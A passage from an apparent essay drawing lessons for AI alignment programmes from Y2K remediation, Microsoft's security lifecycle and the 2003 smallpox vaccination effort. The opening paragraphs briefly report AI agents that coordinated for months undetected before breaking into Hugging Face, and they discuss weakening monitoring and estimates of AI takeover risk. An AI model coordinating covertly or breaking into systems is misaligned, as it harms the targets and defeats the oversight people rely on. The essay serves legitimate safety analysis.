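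Shlegeris's case is stronger on the value of modest work. The agents coordinated for months before the break-in, and Delangue's remark suggests that a routine look at the right logs could have exposed them. Ten people with access to those logs and time to read them might have prevented the worst safety failure in the company's history. They would have needed luck in choosing where to look, but not a large research budget. Evidence of danger, the first item on Shlegeris's list, also proved more effective than argument, because after the break-in provided it, management imposed burdens that no group of ten could have.

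The firings bear on the advice to rely on outside help. One commenter had warned Shlegeris that a company might conclude that people worried about misalignment "constantly cause problems for us" and stop hiring them. If Korbak's account is right, OpenAI fired the three for contact with outside reviewers, whereas on OpenAI's account, a group with little political capital lost them by mishandling information. Both accounts suggest that the ten need clear written permission to talk to outsiders, since a general promise of openness will not protect them.

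People who are convinced of the risk can also gain power by being appointed to senior positions. Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, said in September 2026 that AI companies may need to slow down as research becomes automated and monitoring less reliable (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). In the same week, Paul Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind the company, and its Safety and Security Committee. Christiano had helped invent the method of training AI models on human feedback while at OpenAI, then left in 2021 and founded an alignment research centre. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither the industry nor OpenAI was on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level, and urged outsiders to judge every developer by "externally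 verifiable behavior and results".

Unlike Sutskever, whose influence was personal and ended with a quarrel, Christiano works through a committee with formal authority. It has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). OpenAI had released Astra the week before he arrived.

Christiano has since become more worried. In September he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over the next year at 4%. By November, after AI systems had produced hundreds of new mathematical results in about a month, he spoke of "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He also wanted AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft, which he expected to take months and perhaps a year. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*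 (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people share this view. He thought such a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it. A vote on releases does not let him bring one about directly, because researchers improve algorithms long before there is a model to release.

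## Repairing computers for the year 2000

OpenAI planned its Superalignment work for four years but closed the team before its first anniversary. In the 1990s, the US government sustained a far larger effort for about three years to repair computers that could not handle the year 2000, a problem known as Y2K. The effort gained funding and attention over time, although many of the managers who had to find the staff and money at first treated Y2K as a minor technical matter. Some critics still believe that most of the spending achieved nothing.

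### A fault in two digits

For decades, programmers saved storage space by recording years as two digits, so 1998 became 98. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, explained that computers using this format could not distinguish 2000 from 1900, because both appeared as 00.

Suppose a pension office's program stores years as two digits and works out people's ages by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. For someone born in 1940, it calculates 99 − 40 in 1999 and correctly gets 59. In 2000 it calculates 00 − 40 and gets −40. Depending on how the rest of the program is written, it might then reject the pension claim, stop running, or drop the minus sign and treat a 60-year-old as a 40-year-old. The last outcome is the worst, because nobody would see an error message.

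Programmers had to find every two-digit year and add "19" or "20" in front of it. This was simple in principle, but dates were hidden in so many kinds of programs that the repair was "a huge and tedious undertaking", as The New York Review of Books put it. The chips inside medical devices and factory controls were even harder to check.

### Doubt inside the agencies

The fullest account of how managers resisted comes from the Defense Department. Robert Lieberman, who ran auditing for the department's inspector general, told Congress that most managers had underestimated the complexity of the problem and the effort it would take to fix (Lieberman, 1999, *The Year 2000 Technology Challenge at the Department of Defense*). He said that managers had at first left the matter to their technicians and had resisted moving resources to it early, especially if that slowed other projects. They seldom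 denied that the fault existed, but they thought it could wait or that the usual people would deal with it in the usual way.

Nobody could tell these managers how much damage to expect. In February 1999, after ten hearings, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem (1999) admitted that it "cannot predict what will occur on January 1, 2000". But anyone could demonstrate the fault by setting a computer's clock forward, and GAO described a military command system that failed such a test. *The Year 2000 Computer Problem*, a Congressional Research Service report written after October 1998, found that most business managers and officials by then accepted that the fault was difficult and slow to correct. That belief was enough to get the work done, and managers did not also have to expect a catastrophe.

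Anne Reed, chief information officer at the Agriculture Department, said in Nextgov's *Lessons learned* (2000) that the breakthrough came when managers realised that programmes would stop without proper management attention, and that managers would be held to account if that happened.

### Keeping the agencies at work

GAO placed Y2K on its list of high-risk areas in February 1997 and published a guide, *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, that divided the repair into five phases. In the awareness phase, an agency's leaders accepted that they had a problem and put someone in charge of it. In the assessment phase, the agency listed every system and decided which ones it could not do without. John Koskinen, who later led the national effort, said that no federal agency had a complete inventory of its information technology before Y2K. In the renovation phase, programmers converted, replaced or retired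 systems. They tested the results in the validation phase and put the repaired systems into service in the implementation phase.

GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) describes how pressure on federal agencies grew. From May 1997, the 24 largest departments and agencies had to report their progress every quarter to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office. The budget office judged that only eight were making sufficient progress, and in 1998 it ordered the other sixteen to report monthly. It also moved the deadline for putting repaired systems into service from November 1999 to March 1999, which left nine months to find mistakes.

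Stephen Horn, a California Republican who chaired a House subcommittee on government management, gave agencies letter grades for their progress and announced them to the press. In June 1998 the government as a whole got an F because its progress had slowed (Government Executive, 1998). The grade rose to a D that September, when Horn failed six agencies by name and called the Social Security Administration a "role model" (Government Executive, 1998). It reached C+ in February 1999 and B+ in the last report card that November. The grades were quick to read, and the head of a failing agency could see that other agencies had earned an A. The Energy Department said afterwards that the report cards had caught senior managers' attention and motivated them.

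President Clinton created a council to coordinate the work in February 1998 and chose Koskinen to chair it. Koskinen had been a senior manager at the budget office and had run the government's response to the 1995 shutdowns. In Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (2020), Koskinen suggested that he may also have been chosen because he was the only person willing to take the job. The council set up more than 25 working groups for sectors such as electricity and telecommunications, and published quarterly assessments of how ready each sector was.

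Federal costs rose well beyond the first estimate, which was $2.3 billion according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* testimony on costs. In October 1998 Congress voted $3.35 billion in emergency money alone. Koskinen said this fund let agencies pay for needs they discovered late. The Treasury said it could not have repaired some of its critical systems without the emergency money and the freedom to move its own funds around. Agencies could also rehire retired programmers without cutting their pay or pensions. Superalignment's requests for extra compute, by contrast, were refused.

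In the private sector, much of the mandate came from regulators. Federal examiners checked whether banks, savings institutions and credit unions were ready, and the Securities and Exchange Commission required listed companies to tell investors about significant Y2K costs and risks. GAO told Congress that it had also reviewed the regulators, including those responsible for farm lenders and futures markets. Many companies had been reluctant to discuss their products or their readiness because they feared lawsuits. In October 1998 Congress gave limited legal protection to companies that shared such information, and Koskinen's council credited the law with increasing disclosure.

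### What the checkers found

In June 1998, Nextgov's *GAO* (1998) reported that Joel Willemssen, a GAO director, had warned that agencies would miss the March 1999 deadline at their current pace. Agencies then sped up, and Willemssen (1999), in *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, told Congress that they had declared 92% of their critical systems ready by the deadline. Nextgov's *Agency Y2K Grades* (1999) put the share at 94% in June 1999, and Dorobek (1999), in *Government nearly ready for 2000, administration says*, put it at 99% in November 1999.

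| Date | Critical federal systems declared ready | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | 21% | GAO |
| November 1997 | 27% | Nextgov |
| February 1998 | 35% | Nextgov |
| May 1998 | 40% | Nextgov |
| February 1999 | 79% | Nextgov |
| March 1999 | 92% | Willemssen |
| June 1999 | 94% | Nextgov |
| November 1999 | 99% | Dorobek |
| December 1999 | 99.9% | GAO |

Agencies supplied these figures themselves, and the early ones were unreliable. In November 1997 the Defense Department declared 430 critical systems ready. Its inspector general concluded from a sample that only 25% of them were, according to Nextgov's *DOD reports more systems need Y2K fix* (1998). GCN's *IG* (1999) instead reports the finding as being that managers had tested only 25% of the systems before certifying them. An untested system may still work, so the two accounts differ, but on either one the department did not know which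 of its systems were safe. One of its agencies explained that the first version of the department's plan had let managers certify a system by filling in a checklist instead of testing it.

Pressure from the top had made the reporting worse. Bill Curtis, who ran the department's Y2K effort, told Nextgov that managers had been afraid to admit they would miss the target date "because we 'shot' the messengers". Lieberman thought they had seen the whole thing as "a reporting drill" and assumed that nobody would care about the numbers. Both explanations describe decoupling, since managers satisfied the demand for reports while the repairs lagged. After the inspector general's findings, the department began requiring two certifications for each system. In August 1998 the Secretary of Defense made commanders and senior managers, along with the technicians, responsible for the outcome.

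Percentages could also rise because the list of critical systems shrank. Route Fifty's *DOD is behind schedule in key date code size-up* (1998) reports that Defense had cut its list from 3,695 to 3,143, citing better criteria. By Lieberman's figures, certified systems grew from 706 (24%) to 1,670 (72%) over the following year. The share tripled, but the number grew only 2.4 times. If the total had stayed at its February 1998 level of about 2,940, the share a year later would have been 57%. Some systems probably did not belong on the list, but an outsider who saw only the percentages could not tell how much of the rise came from repairs and how much from reclassifying systems.

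Checks elsewhere had similar results. At the end of 1998, the Department of Health and Human Services declared that 54 systems run by Medicare's outside contractors were ready. A verification contractor then found serious problems, and GAO concluded that none of the 54 was ready. Willemssen also reported that site visits had shown that some states' reports on their progress were too optimistic. One official told GAO that 70% of the data links between federal and state computers were ready, but would not provide supporting documents.

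Even an accurate count of repaired parts could overstate readiness. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Defense Megacenters Year 2000 Program* (1998) found that the department's large data centres had reported 60% of their software products as ready, but no complete domain (a set of products that had to work together) was ready. Horn raised the same problem for public services in Government Executive's *Agencies' systems pass Y2K test, but programs fail* (1999). Medicare or food stamps could fail if a single link between a federal agency, a state and a contractor failed. Government Executive (1999) reported that, with 40 days left, 18 of the 43 programmes the budget office considered most important were still not ready. An agency could repair every system on its list and still be unable to send out benefits, which is an instance of Bromley and Powell's gap between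 means and ends.

The checkers were not fully independent. An inspector general works inside the department under review, and the agencies paid the verification contractors who checked them. Experiments on auditors, described later, test how much such ties matter. GAO and Horn's subcommittee could make bad findings public, which made it harder for agencies to hide them. Lieberman also tried to change how managers thought about tests. He called finding code that still needed repair "a victory, not a defeat", and said he would doubt the rigor of a test that found no faults.

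### What failed in January 2000

Most of the errors that federal agencies reported after the date change were minor. A ground station for a military intelligence satellite system could not process data and did not return to full operation until January 3. A system that warns airports of dangerous winds stopped working at eight sites for about two hours, which could have affected flights in severe weather. Oregon paid some welfare benefits a day late. By mid-February, Medicare's contractors had received at least 50,475 claims with treatment dates in 1900 or 2099, mostly from doctors and other providers who had not upgraded their computers.

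These failures confirm that the fault was real and that three years of repair had not removed all of it. They also show that staff could fix or work around many errors within days. Everyone's repairs were tested at the same moment, which happens in few other preparedness programmes, but a quiet January could mean either that the repairs had worked or that the danger had always been small.

### Was the work needed?

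*The last word on Y2K* (Arthur, 2000) tells a mock-medieval story about a town that hires rat preventers before the year 1000. No rats appear, and the town's leaders complain that they have wasted their money. The leaders are mistaken only if rats were on their way. One way to find out would be to check whether rats came to towns that hired nobody.

In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) compared those who prepared heavily with those who did little, and argued that most of the spending was wasted. He put that spending at an estimated A$12 billion in Australia and up to US$500 billion worldwide. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and its head estimated that only 20% of Italians thought the problem serious. Italy worked only on critical systems, and many experts thought even that work inadequate. The US and Australian governments announced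 plans to withdraw most embassy staff from some unprepared countries. Yet Italy had no serious trouble in January 2000, and neither did the many small businesses and schools that had done little. Quiggin concluded that most organisations should have waited for programs to break and then repaired them, an approach called "fix on failure".

Quiggin also thought the evidence was available before 2000 began. Many organisations had started their 2000 financial year during 1999, some of them badly prepared, and no critical system had failed. The consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35% of all failures would occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since there had been no critical failures in 1999, Quiggin expected none in 2000. This inference is weaker than the comparison with Italy, because accounting programs use dates in the next financial year, while an airport wind alarm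 uses the current date and may show no fault until midnight on December 31.

Defenders of the repair replied that countries such as Italy depended less on computers. Quiggin accepted this for very poor countries but thought it absurd for Italy, and added that countries with older machines should have suffered more. Defenders also argued that late starters benefited from other people's work. When a supplier corrected a widely used program, customers everywhere could install the new version. According to GAO, the Senate's special committee found that countries and companies that started late had gained enormously from shared experience. Quiggin answered that this did not fit the official claim that someone had to check vast numbers of individual devices. He also asked why Australia had not waited too, if waiting worked for Italy. This is a good question for Australia but a less persuasive objection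 for the United States, because somebody had to find the solutions that late starters copied.

Koskinen's council argued that small firms had suffered more failures than they reported, because businesses rarely report a problem they fix quickly. In surveys before the date change, more than 70% of companies said they had already experienced Y2K glitches, and the public had noticed almost none of them. Quiggin took this as evidence that "fix on failure", or repairing systems only after they fail, worked.

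The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Quiggin supported a "vigorous remediation effort" for the most critical systems, and Italy had done at least some work on its own. The comparison therefore suggests that much of the checking of ordinary office systems was unnecessary, but it can't show what would have happened if nobody had repaired the systems for air traffic control or benefit payments. Nobody did the study that might have settled the matter. Australia's official account of the whole effort was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits.

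Support for prevention can disappear as soon as the prevention appears to work. Quiggin (2009), in *An echo of Y2K*, noticed that some commentators who had gone along with the repair became sceptical once the date had passed quietly. An alignment effort would face the same scepticism after every year without a disaster. Its best defence would be a record, kept from the start, of the faults its tests had caught and the harm each could have caused, by its own estimate.

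### What alignment would have to do without

After the repair, the budget office itself warned against drawing too many lessons from it. In comments to GAO, it called Y2K a finite problem with a fixed deadline, much simpler than computer security, where the threat keeps changing. It added that Y2K had needed no long-term research.

The fixed date weakened the most common doubt, that the problem could wait, because managers had less time each month and no executive could postpone January 1, 2000. The budget office's earlier deadline of March 1999 carried weight because everyone knew the real one would follow, although only 13 of the 24 big agencies met it in full. Alignment has no such date. AI companies have launch dates, but these usually work against safety, because a company can release a product on time with the safety work unfinished, and nothing may go wrong that day. A company can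 set its own deadline for alignment research, as OpenAI did, but its executives can also drop it.

People working toward a fixed date also know when they can stop. Koskinen's council closed at the end of March 2000, according to Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000). That September, GAO complained that the government had not maintained the same focused leadership, and reported significant security weaknesses at 24 of the largest federal agencies. Some habits and inventories outlasted the urgency. Alignment work would have to continue after each release, since the next model may have faults that the last one lacked.

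Engineers also knew what fault they were looking for. They could set a clock forward, watch a program fail, repair it and run the test again, so they could tell when each system was fixed. Testing whole services was harder, and agencies agreed on what "ready" meant only after GAO and the budget office intervened and the agencies had been embarrassed. Alignment researchers don't have a known fault to look for or an equivalent test, since they can't set a clock forward to see how a future model will act.

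Fear of blame did the most to make doubters cooperate. Quiggin pointed out that anyone who argued for repairing systems only after they failed had little to gain from being right and a lot to lose from being wrong. If a system failed, jurors would easily understand that the company had ignored a well-known fault. So repairing it in advance was the safe choice even for a manager who thought the work pointless. The same fear kept companies from sharing what they knew until Congress intervened, and it encouraged visible effort whether or not it was useful.

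AI developers face some legal risk too, but proving that neglected alignment work caused a particular harm would be much harder than proving that a two-digit year did. Legislators could make this easier, for example by requiring companies to keep test records that a court could examine, but they cannot give AI developers the known fault and fixed deadline that programmers had before 2000.

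## Microsoft's security programme since 2002

Unlike Y2K work, software security has no end date, because attackers look for new flaws for as long as people use a product. In 2002 Microsoft, which had grown by adding features, ordered thousands of developers to put security first. It made this a permanent routine, but hackers still read US officials' email in 2023, and a government review board blamed the company's culture.

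### The worms and the memo

In the summer and autumn of 2001, the worms Code Red and Nimda, malicious programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, spread through computers running Microsoft software. Steve Lipner, who managed the company's response, described it as "pretty awful and chaotic" in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. Customers had been complaining for some time. In *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative*, Swoyer (2002) quoted the analyst Dan Kusnetzky, who said Microsoft had patched each program as problems surfaced instead of reconsidering the design that let attackers in.

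Microsoft had acted as though existing methods were enough. It was proud of how quickly it issued patches but spent much less on prevention. According to Lipner, a team of two or three people had to review all the code in Windows for security flaws, which he later called "a completely naive approach".

In December 2001 Michael Howard, a Microsoft security engineer, spent two hours explaining software flaws to Bill Gates, the company's cofounder and chief software architect. Howard gave Gates a copy of *Writing Secure Code*, a book Howard had co-written. Gates emailed the following Monday to say he had read and loved it, according to Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022). On January 15, 2002, Gates sent all full-time staff a memo announcing an initiative called Trustworthy Computing. He wrote that Microsoft had made its products attractive by adding features, but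 that when features and security conflicted, "we need to choose security".

The Register printed Gates's memo in *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) and suspected that it was a publicity exercise. Gates had cited a change to the Outlook email program as a good example, and The Register replied that Microsoft had made this simple fix only after years of public humiliation. In *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing* (2002), Cherry pointed out that this was Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, but thought it more likely to succeed than the others because it came from the top of the company.

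### Two months without new features

In late 2001, the one to two thousand people building a component called .NET stopped all other work to do security reviews until they thought the product was fit to ship. Lipner's group then proposed the same for Windows and took the plan up through management. Lipner recalled that "nobody had ever said yes, but nobody had ever said no", and suddenly they were shutting down Windows development.

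In the last week of January 2002, about four people trained 8,500 others in a room that held 950. From February 1 until the end of March, everyone who contributed to Windows worked only on security. Two months of work by 8,500 people is about 1,400 person-years. Stevenson's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner* describes a database that recorded which developer had signed off on each file in Windows. The teams behind Office, SQL Server, Exchange and other products then stopped their regular work for one to two months each.

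The work was often clumsy. Lipner admitted that the trainers knew barely more than the developers and that their early methods were "immature and pretty awful". He said one of their biggest mistakes was trying to teach everyone penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), because most developers would never be good at it.

Because all feature work on Windows stopped at once, developers could spend February looking for flaws without falling behind their colleagues.

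### The Security Development Lifecycle

Microsoft could not repeat the shutdown every few months, so Lipner's group wanted a permanent process. In 2004 it proposed one to the company's senior leaders. The meeting ended early because Steve Ballmer, the chief executive, declared that the company would do it. The process, called the Security Development Lifecycle, became mandatory that July.

*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes what Microsoft's programme required. It covered any software likely to handle personal data, run inside an organization or connect to a network, exempting little beyond stand-alone programs such as games for very young children. Engineers had to take security training every year. Each product team also had a "security buddy", an adviser from a central security team who explained early on what the team would have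 to show before shipping.

While designing a product, the team built a threat model that listed what the software had to protect, how an attacker could reach it, what harm could follow and how likely that was. The team then chose a countermeasure.

A development team can turn a general worry about privacy into a few lines of code and a test that anyone can repeat. Suppose a company is building a website where employees read their payslips, and each payslip's web address ends in the employee's number. Employee 1041 might change the address to end in 1042 and read a colleague's payslip. This takes no skill, so the team rates it as likely. As a countermeasure, the team makes the website check that the number in the address belongs to the person who has signed in. A tester then signs in as 1041, requests the payslip for 1042 and confirms that the site blocks the request.

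Microsoft's security team considered threat modelling the most valuable part of its security process. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) describes a four-step version meant for engineers with only a little security expertise.

Coding rules then prohibited common mistakes such as the buffer overrun, in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold and overwrites whatever comes next, sometimes with an attacker's instructions. The C language's strcpy function can cause this because it copies text without checking the length. A company can ban such functions and require safer replacements, and a scanner will find every use of a banned function whether or not the programmer thinks it matters. *Threat-Driven Software Development* (Howard, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) says that Microsoft built checks for most of the lifecycle's technical requirements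 into the tools its developers already used.

Other tools searched the code for less obvious errors or used fuzzing, which means repeatedly feeding a program malformed data to see whether it fails. Because the tools missed some flaws, trained developers also had to read the code.

Two to six months before completion, the central security team carried out a Final Security Review. The team interviewed the product's developers, checked the software against newly reported attacks on similar products and, for major releases, tried to break into it. It also re-examined every bug that developers had first labelled a security problem and later decided was harmless. This check was sensible because developers in a hurry could easily hide a problem by relabelling it. If the reviewers found a pattern of flaws, the product team had to return to the earlier step where those flaws should have been caught.

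No covered product could ship without the review. Lipner and Howard call it "not simply a pass/fail exercise" and say that it gave the product team and top management an overall picture of the software's security. They do not describe reviewers having a veto, so blocking a release depended on executives who were willing to act on bad news. The reviewers were outside the product team but worked for the same company, so they were not an independent check.

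### Fewer flaws, or fewer reports?

Windows Server 2003, the first version of Windows to go through most of this process, had fewer reported flaws than its predecessor, and they were less severe. Its web server needed one security bulletin in two years, for a component that was switched off by default. Lipner and Howard found this encouraging but thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions.

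They had reason to be cautious, because such counts depend partly on how hard outsiders look for flaws. A single bulletin can also cover several flaws. And when a company switches a risky feature off by default, fewer customers are exposed, but the code behind the feature may be no better than before. Lipner also cited a fairer comparison, in which the security researcher Dan Kaminsky fuzzed different versions of Office and the number of bugs fell from almost 100 in Office 2003 to seven in Office 2010. That is strong evidence of progress against flaws that malformed data can trigger, but fuzzing doesn't test how well a company protects its passwords and keys.

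Nobody had a test for when security as a whole was finished. *Results, Not Resolutions* (Schneier on Security, 2002) warned within days of the memo that progress toward trustworthy software would be harder to judge than progress on features. In *Twenty Years of Scaling Threat Modeling*, Adam Shostack, who worked on Microsoft's threat modelling, recalls asking a manager what success would look like. The manager told him to work that out himself and "convince people you have it right". OpenAI later set much the same standard for Superalignment.

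Vulnerability counts became even less informative as Microsoft moved its products online. When a company fixes a flaw in its own data centres, customers have nothing to install, so cloud providers do not always disclose the flaw publicly. A company's published count can therefore fall simply because its customers have moved to the cloud. In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts that studied major cyber incidents, called for providers to disclose all such flaws.

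### A key nobody replaced

The lifecycle dated from a time when Microsoft sold software on discs and customers ran it themselves. A cloud service has no final version, and Microsoft has to keep running it safely every day. Howard and colleagues, writing from inside the company, say that Microsoft built Azure and Exchange Online under the lifecycle but that running them safely required more. In 2014 Microsoft dissolved the Trustworthy Computing group as a separate unit. Later failures are hard to trace to that decision, because the lifecycle survived it and the worst of the decisions that the board criticised came in 2021.

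That decision concerned signing keys. When someone signs in to a cloud service, the service issues a digital pass called a token and signs it with a secret key to show that it is genuine. Anyone who steals the key can forge a pass in another person's name. On the payslip website, a forger with a pass for employee 1042 would get 1042's payslip, even though the check in the threat model would work as designed.

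In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to get into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and had meant to retire it in March 2021. It replaced keys for consumer accounts by hand, although it had automated the process for business accounts. After a major outage linked to that manual process, it stopped replacing consumer keys altogether, and it had no alert to warn staff when a key was too old.

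Microsoft stopped changing the keys after an outage. A review before release could hardly have caught this, because nothing was being released. Gates's rule about features didn't settle the matter either, because his memo had listed keeping services available as a goal alongside security. Someone under pressure to prevent another outage could easily have thought a pause was the responsible choice. The mistake was leaving the pause in place for two years without a substitute.

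The lifecycle did cover the other fault, which was that a key for consumer accounts could open business email because Microsoft had not updated its code to tell the two kinds of key apart. Under the lifecycle, teams modelled threats one component at a time, which may explain why nobody noticed a flaw that arose from two sign-in systems sharing a service.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the theft, using a type of log available only to customers who paid extra. Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the hackers had got the key, but it still did not know the answer when the board finished its review nine months later.

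### What the review board concluded

The board found that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". It said the company had drifted away from Gates's memo, and it listed decisions that gave security too little weight. The board also faulted Microsoft's public statements. In September 2023 the company published a probable explanation for the theft. By November it had told the board that this account was inaccurate, but it did not correct the account until March 2024, after repeated questions. The board disagreed with Microsoft's claim that the errors were "not material".

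Howard and colleagues instead say that government hackers and organized criminals became far more capable after 2010, so Microsoft had to rethink its defences. That is true, but rival companies faced the same attackers. The board interviewed Google, Amazon and Oracle and found that they had controls Microsoft lacked. Google had rebuilt its sign-in system after hackers broke into the company in 2009, and it replaced keys automatically wherever it could. The comparison makes it hard to put most of the blame on stronger attackers.

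Microsoft's routines outlasted the enthusiasm of 2002. Its tools kept finding the flaws they were built to find, however developers felt about security. Belief in the risk mattered more where no routine applied and someone had to notice an old key and insist on dealing with it. AI companies that test models only before launch would have a similar gap. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was still in testing, so it had not yet had a release review.

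### Paying people to care

Microsoft had announced its Secure Future Initiative programme in November 2023, before the board finished its work. Two months later the company disclosed that Russian government hackers had reached its executives' email by guessing the password of an old test account. The account had no second sign-in check and was not part of any product.

In May 2024 Charlie Bell, then head of security, announced that part of senior leaders' pay would depend on meeting security plans and milestones, The Verge Today reported. Leaders would also review progress weekly and report to the board quarterly, according to Computer Weekly. Security then became a "core priority" in every employee's performance review. GeekWire noted that reviews affect bonuses but Microsoft did not say by how much. The company later dropped its diversity requirement from reviews, and People Matters, citing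 the Wall Street Journal, reported that this left security as the only priority every employee had to include.

Tying pay to security can give doubters a reason to cooperate. A manager who thinks an attack unlikely may still want the bonus, and an engineer can spend a week securing an old system without worrying that only new features will count at review time. It can also give executives a personal reason to keep security spending they might otherwise cut.

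People may work toward the measure itself. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that more than 99% of full-time staff completed the company's compulsory training, but finishing a course is among the easiest ways to satisfy a reviewer, and it does not show that anyone would now question a two-year-old pause. Rewarding a low count of known flaws would be worse, because it would discourage people from looking for them. An AI company that wanted to pay for alignment work would do better to reward staff for finding faults, including in their own models, and to have someone outside the team judge how serious those faults were.

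Microsoft also chooses the milestones. In April 2025 it said it was close to finishing five of the initiative's 28 objectives, according to Yahoo Finance's *Microsoft strengthens in-house cyber governance, training*. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) put three objectives at their target, three near completion and twelve at "significant progress". If there were still 28 objectives, the other ten had not reached that stage. But Microsoft says its objectives may shift as threats change, so outsiders cannot be sure the two reports cover the same list. Changing the list is reasonable when attackers change their methods, but it is also convenient for executives whose pay depends on the objectives.

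### The record through 2026

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) put the effort at the equivalent of 35,000 engineers working full time. Still, Microsoft did not repeat the shutdown of 2002, although the board had urged it to consider putting security ahead of new features for a while. For that reason, *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejected the company's claim to be running the largest security engineering effort in history, while accepting that the company seemed sincere.

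Several of the measures address the failures of 2023 and 2024. By July 2026 a strong second sign-in check protected 99.97% of user-device combinations at Microsoft. But that percentage covers only the accounts Microsoft knows it has, and the Russian hackers got in through a neglected account, so removing 1.4 million unused apps may matter more. Microsoft has also built a system of AI agents that examines a service's code, sign-in settings and network together to find dangers that arise only in combination. Microsoft's engineers confirmed more than 90% of what the agents reported, so the system raises few false alarms, but the figure doesn't measure how many dangers it misses.

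The initiative has also survived a change of leader. In February 2026 Hayete Gallot took over as head of security and Bell moved to a job in engineering quality. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, wrote in *Updates in two of our core priorities* (2026) that Bell had wanted the move. The July report followed as usual. By contrast, OpenAI's Superalignment team ended when its leaders left.

It is harder to establish whether customers are safer. Practical 365's *Practical Protection* found it difficult to tell from outside whether the initiative was working, and noted that Microsoft had promised quarterly progress reports. The July 2026 report was the fourth in nearly three years. Company leaders told Geller (2026), in *Accountability, oversight and AI*, that they were seeing results, but their pay depends partly on those results. In 2024, the review board had recommended that the US government's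 cybersecurity agency verify each year which protections the major cloud companies had in place, and publish the findings and the name of any company that refused to answer.

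## The 2003 US smallpox vaccination programme

In December 2002 the US government announced a plan to vaccinate about 500,000 health workers against smallpox within 30 days. The vaccine had known dangers, and the disease no longer existed. The health workers were free to refuse, unlike Microsoft's developers, whose employer could order them to stop adding features. Eighteen months after vaccination began, fewer than 40,000 had agreed to be vaccinated.

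### The feared attack

Smallpox spreads between people and kills about 30% of those infected. The World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980, and after that only two laboratories, in Atlanta and in Russia, were supposed to keep the virus. The terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001 made officials worry that someone else had it too. In November 2002 newspapers reported that a US intelligence review listed four countries, including Iraq and North Korea, suspected of holding secret stocks, according to the Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005). The institute advises the government on health. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal agency running the programme, had asked it for an outside panel.

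President George W. Bush announced the plan on December 13, 2002. The first people vaccinated would join response teams that could investigate an outbreak, treat patients and vaccinate everyone else. A second phase would cover up to 10 million more health workers, police officers and firefighters, and a third would offer the vaccine to members of the public who insisted on it. Bush said the government had no information that an attack was imminent.

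The figure of 500,000 had little basis. In June 2002 the government's immunisation advisers recommended vaccinating at most 20,000 people. They raised this to 500,000 in October, after press reports that the administration was considering that number. They reasoned that people with smallpox would go to the nearest emergency department, not to a specially designated hospital. But their chairman, John Modlin, admitted that the total was a "back-of-the-envelope" calculation of roughly 5,100 hospitals times 100 staff each.

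State and local health departments had less than three weeks to write their plans. The CDC told them to pay for the work from their existing bioterrorism grants, but by March 2003 they had committed an average of 93% of that money. The CDC's director estimated that giving the vaccine cost $13 a person. GAO's *Smallpox Vaccination* (2003) cites two surveys of health departments that also counted planning and follow-up, and their averages were $204 and $265 a person. The departments had a poorly funded mandate, but hospitals and individual workers could decline to take part.

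### Why health workers refused

In two surveys in late 2002, 61% of 1,165 and 73% of 1,701 health workers, mostly in emergency departments, said they were willing to have the vaccine. The programme eventually reached 8% of its target of 500,000. The people surveyed were not a sample of that target group, but the gap is too wide for this to explain much of it. Saying yes to a survey did not commit anyone to being vaccinated, and few respondents could have known the terms they would later face.

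The Institute of Medicine gathered the reasons for refusal from surveys, interviews, testimony and many press reports, but did not say how many people gave each one. One reason was the vaccine's side effects. In the 1960s, between 14 and 52 of every million people vaccinated for the first time had a life-threatening reaction, and one or two died. At those rates, 500,000 first vaccinations would cause 7 to 26 life-threatening reactions and perhaps one death. Many health workers had been vaccinated as children, which lowered their risk. But the vaccine contains a live virus that can spread to other people, and hospitals had many patients with weakened immune systems.

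People made ill by the vaccine might have had to bear the cost themselves, because the programme began on January 24, 2003, without a law to compensate them. Officials expected sick leave, insurance and state workers' compensation to cover them, but those schemes varied and often paid only part of a salary. Relias Media's *More questions raised about smallpox vaccinations* reported that two large health workers' unions asked for a delay in January and said they could not recommend volunteering. Bush signed a compensation law on April 30, more than three months after the first vaccinations.

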